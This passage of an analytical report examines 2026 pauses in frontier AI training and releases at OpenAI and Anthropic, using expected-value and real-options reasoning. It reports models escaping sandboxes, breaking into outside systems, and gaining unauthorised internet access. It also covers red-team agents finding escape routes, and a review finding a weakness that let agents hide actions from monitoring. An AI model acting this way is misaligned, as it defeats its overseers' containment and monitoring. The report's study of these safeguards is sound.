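|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
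| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November | The start of its next training run, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for training, open-ended for releases |

Most of these decisions followed incidents in which AI agents exceeded what their developers had authorised. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped using *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results, to prepare models for release. According to OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run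 stayed on hold until August 28.

Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, which implies that the work could resume once it met them. OpenAI still released the model in early September, so the pause can't have delayed it for long.

Anthropic's halt in August was more selective. After the discovery that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during badly configured tests, the company said in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused the higher-risk environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Other training could continue, so the halt cost less than a full one. That is a good trade-off if the danger lies in those environments, but it does little about a model that has already learned the wrong goals elsewhere.

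### What OpenAI learned in 11 days

OpenAI's September pause was wider. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that one of the company's research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it was restarting reinforcement learning and "internal inference", which means running the models inside the company. This suggests that customers kept their service during the pause.

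During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

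The pause therefore produced information quickly, because OpenAI looked for it. Most of that information was about containment rather than whether the models were misaligned. It can still be a reason to resume, because better containment can reduce the loss from a misaligned model even if the probability of misalignment stays the same. In the example with a 25 percent probability of misalignment, continuing has a positive expected value once that loss falls from 100 to below 60.

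OpenAI chose the condition for resuming and decided that it had met it, and outsiders have not confirmed how much better the containment is. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

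The pause probably cost OpenAI little. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, so it could have lost at most roughly $1.5 billion in sales over the 11 days, even if it had served nobody. The delay to later models may have cost more. Rivals did not pause with it, and Anthropic kept releasing new models during the autumn.

### Withholding a release, delaying a start

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. These results are fairly direct evidence of a fault, though a model may overstep its instructions through carelessness as well as hidden aims.

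Withholding a model protects the public from the risks of its wide use, but the state hazard inside the company remains. The developer can still release the model later if it finds a remedy, so it mainly loses time and early sales. OpenAI missed its revenue forecast in November, but that is not evidence that the shelved release caused the shortfall.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the start of *pre-training*, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company had also put off the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

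A company loses least by waiting if it has not yet spent anything, as in Trigeorgis's oil project. Anthropic is also trying to learn during the delay. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that the company moved dozens of employees into security, safeguards and alignment, with more than 100 to follow. This resembles the more effective pause in Gan's scenario, except that Gan's lab moved its computing power into safety research.

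Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on future models. The rule is meant to slow the pace at which AI systems improve their successors. It is weak compared with the lag of about nine months that the AI Futures Project suggested, and researchers can still use the previous model during the 14 days.

Amodei called the delays in launching models "costly" for the company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on November 19, and its value reached $2 trillion that day before settling at around $1.3 trillion. The Scripps News report on the announcement already gave the lower figure, so the fall is poor evidence of how investors judged the delay.

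In February, Anthropic argued that it couldn't promise to pause alone. In November, it delayed training and releases without any sign that its rivals would do the same, so dropping the pledge did not mean that it would never stop. But it will continue only if it is satisfied with its own progress, and a team under pressure can be satisfied too easily. The January review at least sets a date for the decision.

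None of the companies in the table abandoned a programme the way General Motors abandoned Cruise. Each kept its staff, its chips and its plans for stronger models. This is roughly consistent with the real-options and expected-value models when evidence is ambiguous and stopping is easy to reverse. But companies would act the same way if they stopped just long enough to fix a visible fault and calm their critics. A better test would be whether a company stays stopped after an expensive pause reveals bad news, but OpenAI's pause was too short and its fixes too quick to provide one.

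### Who wants to slow down?

In September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators regardless of what other companies did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment.

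Fudenberg and Koh note that Hassabis and Musk also voiced support. They also mention an open letter in which over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to back joint work with other countries on the tools that pacing would require. An executive gives up little by endorsing a slowdown, so rivals learn little from the endorsement. The evaluators matter more because they could reveal progress that a company would otherwise hide. Altman's promise is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer matching another's restraint.

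ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His position is consistent if each company bears most of the danger from its own models, but not if a catastrophe would harm everyone. If Meta is close enough to take the lead while others slow down, his dissent also matters more than another endorsement would.

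Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. That suspicion is reasonable, since a leader gains from a slowdown that preserves its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, however, the leader lets its rival catch up. Companies that call for pacing could make their motives more believable by agreeing to let their rivals do the same.

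The US government has declined to slow development. The Associated Press reported in late September that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and that leading companies had signed a voluntary accord with him to police themselves. Companies therefore still decide for themselves whether to stop. In November, Amodei asked for measures beyond the accord, including mandatory tests by government agencies or independent organisations, and risk assessments that cover models in internal use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish policy proposals on the pace of development.

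Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully companies build and how societies govern them, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risk very small. Amodei is right that a company can change the odds, and the calculations in this report allow for that when a pause produces better safeguards. But if a developer believes more work can always make its model safe, no test result will ever convince it that it has to stop. Adner and Levinthal's research team has the same problem, because it can always try another method.
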